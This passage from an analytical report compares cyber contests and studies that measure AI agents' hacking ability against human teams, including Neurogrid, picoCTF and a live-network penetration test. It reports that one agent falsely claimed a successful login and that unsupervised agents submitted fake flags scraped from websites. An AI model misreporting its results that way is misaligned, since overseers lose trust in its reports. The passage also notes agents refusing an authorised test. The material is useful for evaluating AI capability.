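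An open prize thus gives a minimum estimate of what AI can do, as an in-house test does, but the estimate from a prize is sometimes higher and more useful. A prize is less reliable as evidence that the AI worked alone. The agents were supposed to be fully autonomous, but Petrov and Volkov mention no independent check of this, and some of their descriptions of the agents come from the entrants.

### Neurogrid

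Hack The Box held a much bigger comparison, called Neurogrid, in November 2025. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 1,337 human-only teams and 156 AI-agent teams registered. They had 72 hours to solve the same 36 challenges. The analysis covers the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-agent teams that attempted at least one challenge.

People could oversee the agents, so it matters what those people did. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an agent that came fifth, capturing 38 of 45 flags (some challenges had more than one). The entrant, 0ca, launched the agent, watched for it to stop, and encouraged it to try new approaches when it gave up. 0ca does not regard this as manual intervention and solved no challenge by hand. But Pwn2Own's ban on interaction after the start would rule it out, and a well-timed suggestion to try something else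 could save a run. 0ca published the records of every attempt, so readers can judge how much the encouragement mattered.

Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that AI teams overall solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams, but that the ratio fell to 1.69 among the top 5% of teams. The leading AI teams also worked three to four times faster. However, the best AI team solved 32 of the 36 challenges, while one human team solved them all.

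The ratio of 3.2 probably exaggerates the benefit of AI. OODA Loop's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of AI teams finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams. But people who connect an agent to the contest are likely to be keener, and perhaps more skilled, than the average person who signs up. Comparing only the top 5% reduces this problem but leaves very few AI teams, about six if the percentage refers to those that took part. The human victory is also hard to interpret, because humans had eight times as many teams and so more chances to win.

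SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained more from AI than beginners did. Hack The Box concludes in its press release that AI "does not eliminate the need for human expertise". The company sells training and so benefits from this conclusion, though the human team's perfect score gives it some support. Hack The Box would have had to assign access to AI at random to show that AI caused the difference between teams.

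### Professionals and agents on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* tested fewer participants in a more realistic setting. Ten professionals and seven AI systems, including the researchers' own ARTEMIS, worked on a university's live computer science network, where a careless scan could have disrupted real users.

The researchers had unusually clear permission. The university already had a policy that protected people who looked for flaws and forbade destructive actions. The scope listed 12 sections of the network and excluded suppliers and cloud providers. A researcher watched every agent in real time and could stop it by ending its process, shutting down its computer or cutting its connection. A member of the university's IT staff also watched the network. No person or AI agent went outside the scope. The researchers also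 recorded the professionals' screens, and every participant worked from the same kind of virtual machine.

Each valid flaw earned points for its severity and for how hard it was to find and exploit. Participants lost some credit if they confirmed a flaw but did not exploit it.

| Participant | Valid flaws | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 9 | 95.2 |
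| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 19.4 |

Any such formula is debatable, but ARTEMIS's good result does not depend much on this one. The version that used a mixture of models came second overall. It would also have come second if ranked by severity alone, and third if ranked by difficulty alone or by the number of valid flaws.

The version that outscored nine of the ten professionals cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour and outscored five.

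Of GPT-5's three scores, the one in ARTEMIS was nearly three times the one in CyAgent, which shows how much the harness matters. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same models without any refusals. A test of only Claude Code and MAPTA would have measured their safeguards rather than their ability to carry out attacks.

ARTEMIS also made more false reports than the professionals. For example, after trying some default passwords, it reported that it had logged in because it received a response that normally indicates success, but the server had only sent it back to the login page. However, ARTEMIS broke into an old server that every professional had missed. Their browsers couldn't load the outdated page, but ARTEMIS didn't need a browser.

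The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found but it had missed. With enough help, it found each at least once. This suggests that it struggled more to notice promising leads than to carry out an attack, though four flaws are too few to be sure.

The network had real software and real mistakes, but the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. The professionals had about ten working hours, whereas a commercial test usually lasts one to two weeks. The study is therefore good evidence that agents could find serious flaws in this network in 2025, but weak evidence about whether they could have avoided being caught.

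### Leaderboards for bug bounties

Petrov and Volkov suspect that some start-ups ignored their contest because a high ranking in a bug bounty programme already gave them credibility. The best-known case is XBOW, which sells automated security testing. In 2025 its system reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other companies.

Somebody other than the entrant normally checks a report before accepting it, so an accepted report is good evidence that the flaw exists. But it does not show that an AI system found the flaw alone, because people may have picked the target, discarded bad reports or improved good ones.

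A leaderboard rank is harder to interpret than a single report. Researchers climb by accumulating accepted reports, which favours a system that can examine thousands of websites around the clock. Such a system might overtake a person who spends months on one very difficult flaw. Some of the best researchers may also work for private clients and never appear on the leaderboard. Being first is impressive, but it is better evidence of how productively a system finds acceptable flaws than of how difficult an attack it can manage. To judge skill, readers would also want the number of rejected reports, the severity of the accepted ones, the cost and an account of what the company's staff did.

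### The vanishing gap between teams

Until recently, scores in capture-the-flag contests for people were a reasonable guide to the contestants' skill. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) help to run picoCTF, a contest at Carnegie Mellon University for students and other learners that attracted 14,286 participants in 2026. They argue in *Skill or Shortcut?* that picoCTF scores are no longer a reasonable guide to skill.

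| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | Points between 1st and 50th | Leading teams that finished everything within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

The 2022 points gap is not directly comparable with the others, because the organisers changed the set of challenges that year. But there was a clear break in 2026, when the median time before somebody solved a hard challenge fell from around 40 minutes to five. Beginners improved too, and nearly half of the active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge.

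Kearns and colleagues did not record who used AI, so they had to infer the cause by ruling out other explanations. Leaked answers usually produce a late burst of solutions from weaker teams, but in 2026 the fast solutions began as soon as the contest opened. The organisers say the challenges were as difficult as before, but the only evidence for this is their own judgement. More talented entrants would not easily explain why people who returned after 2023 were much less likely to improve their relative position than people who returned earlier, though this argument is weaker because it is harder to move up when everybody else is improving. AI still seems by far the most likely cause.

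Some participants evidently left their agents unsupervised. The agents found websites that claimed to list the contest's flags, copied fake flags from them and submitted these without checking. A few participants contacted the organisers to dispute their disqualification, saying they had not meant to cheat.

OtterSec, the auditing firm that set up a fund to save such contests, sees the same narrowing gap between the winners and the rest of the top ten at every level of event. It says that GPT-5.5 can solve most medium-hard challenges at the first attempt, so organisers can't stay ahead simply by making them harder.

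### Why the scores no longer separate people from machines

Scores can't rank fifty teams that all reach the maximum. Even below the maximum, many combinations of human skill, AI ability and spending can produce the same score.

In picoCTF, the average share of hard challenges that teams solved rose from roughly 6% to a little over 18%. Suppose it was exactly 18%. About 13% of the teams might have used AI systems that solved everything, while the others continued to solve 6%:

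0.13 × 100% + 0.87 × 6% ≈ 18%

Or half the teams might have used much weaker AI that solved 30%:

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 6% = 18%

In one case AI is nearly perfect at these challenges, and in the other it fails at most of them. The organisers can't tell from the scores which is right, or whether the people became better or worse. A bigger contest wouldn't help, because it would only measure the same 18% more precisely. The organisers need to know who used AI, and preferably how.

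### What organisers have changed

Some contests now label AI agents. In its 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, Hack The Box gave agents their own accounts, and 54 teams had at least one. Help Net Security reports that 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100 had agents. Agents made up 2.7% of accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. Labelling agents is much better than recording nothing, but the figures probably understate AI use, since a player can ask a chatbot for help and submit the flag from a personal account. Hack The Box doesn't claim that agents caused the high rankings, and strong teams may have adopted them earlier.

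Other organisers run separate contests for AI agents, such as AgentCTF and CSIRT-MU's AICA Challenge. This removes doubt about whether a team used AI, but not about what people did to prepare or guide the agent.

A ban on AI works best where somebody can watch the players, and would be hard to enforce on thousands of strangers at home. OtterSec suggests more contests in person, or live rounds in which players share their screens. Kearns and colleagues likewise expect meaningful comparisons between people to move to classrooms and clubs, while worldwide contests become places to learn.

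OtterSec prefers to accept AI and change the scoring. In June 2026 the person who wrote its post ran a challenge in which teams had to work out how a shooting game communicated over the network, then build cheats and bots to beat one another. Because teams scored by winning matches, there was no maximum score for all of them to reach. The format apparently rewarded effort and ingenuity, though the writer admits that it is unclear how to adapt it to attacks on websites or cryptography. It also measures people and AI together, so it can rank teams again but can't show how much the AI contributed.

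Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025) came closer to separating them. In this contest, which offered $100,000 in prizes, participants attacked alone in some scenarios and guided an AI agent in others. They also had to complete a survey beforehand so that the organisers could account for their existing skill. This is a sensible way to measure how much AI adds, provided that people in the solo scenarios really work alone. A stronger design would choose at random who uses AI on each challenge, and have everyone work in a room with a referee.

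The table compares the contests that bear most directly on what AI systems can attack.

| Contest | Rules on human help | Permission | Logs | Verification | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 | None during the game | Purpose-built programs on an isolated network | Public, with traces of successful attacks | Automatic proof of each attack, then an audit | 82 programs |
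| AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 | None during the game | The organisers' copies of open-source projects | Central records, but teams chose which system records to send | Organisers tested proofs and repairs | 63 planted flaws in 48 scored projects |
| AI vs. Humans, 2025 | None, by the entrants' account | Files to attack on the entrant's own computer | Published results and times | Flags | 20 challenges |
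| Neurogrid, 2025 | Supervision allowed | The organisers' own challenges | Contest records, and some entrants' published attempts | Flags | 36 challenges |
| ARTEMIS study, 2025 | Agents worked alone, with a person able to stop them | The university's policy and a written scope | Screen recordings and live monitoring of agents | Researchers and IT staff checked the flaws | One network of about 8,000 machines |
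| HackerOne leaderboard | Up to the entrant | Each programme's published scope | Mostly held by the entrant | Checks on each reported flaw | Whichever products the entrant chooses |
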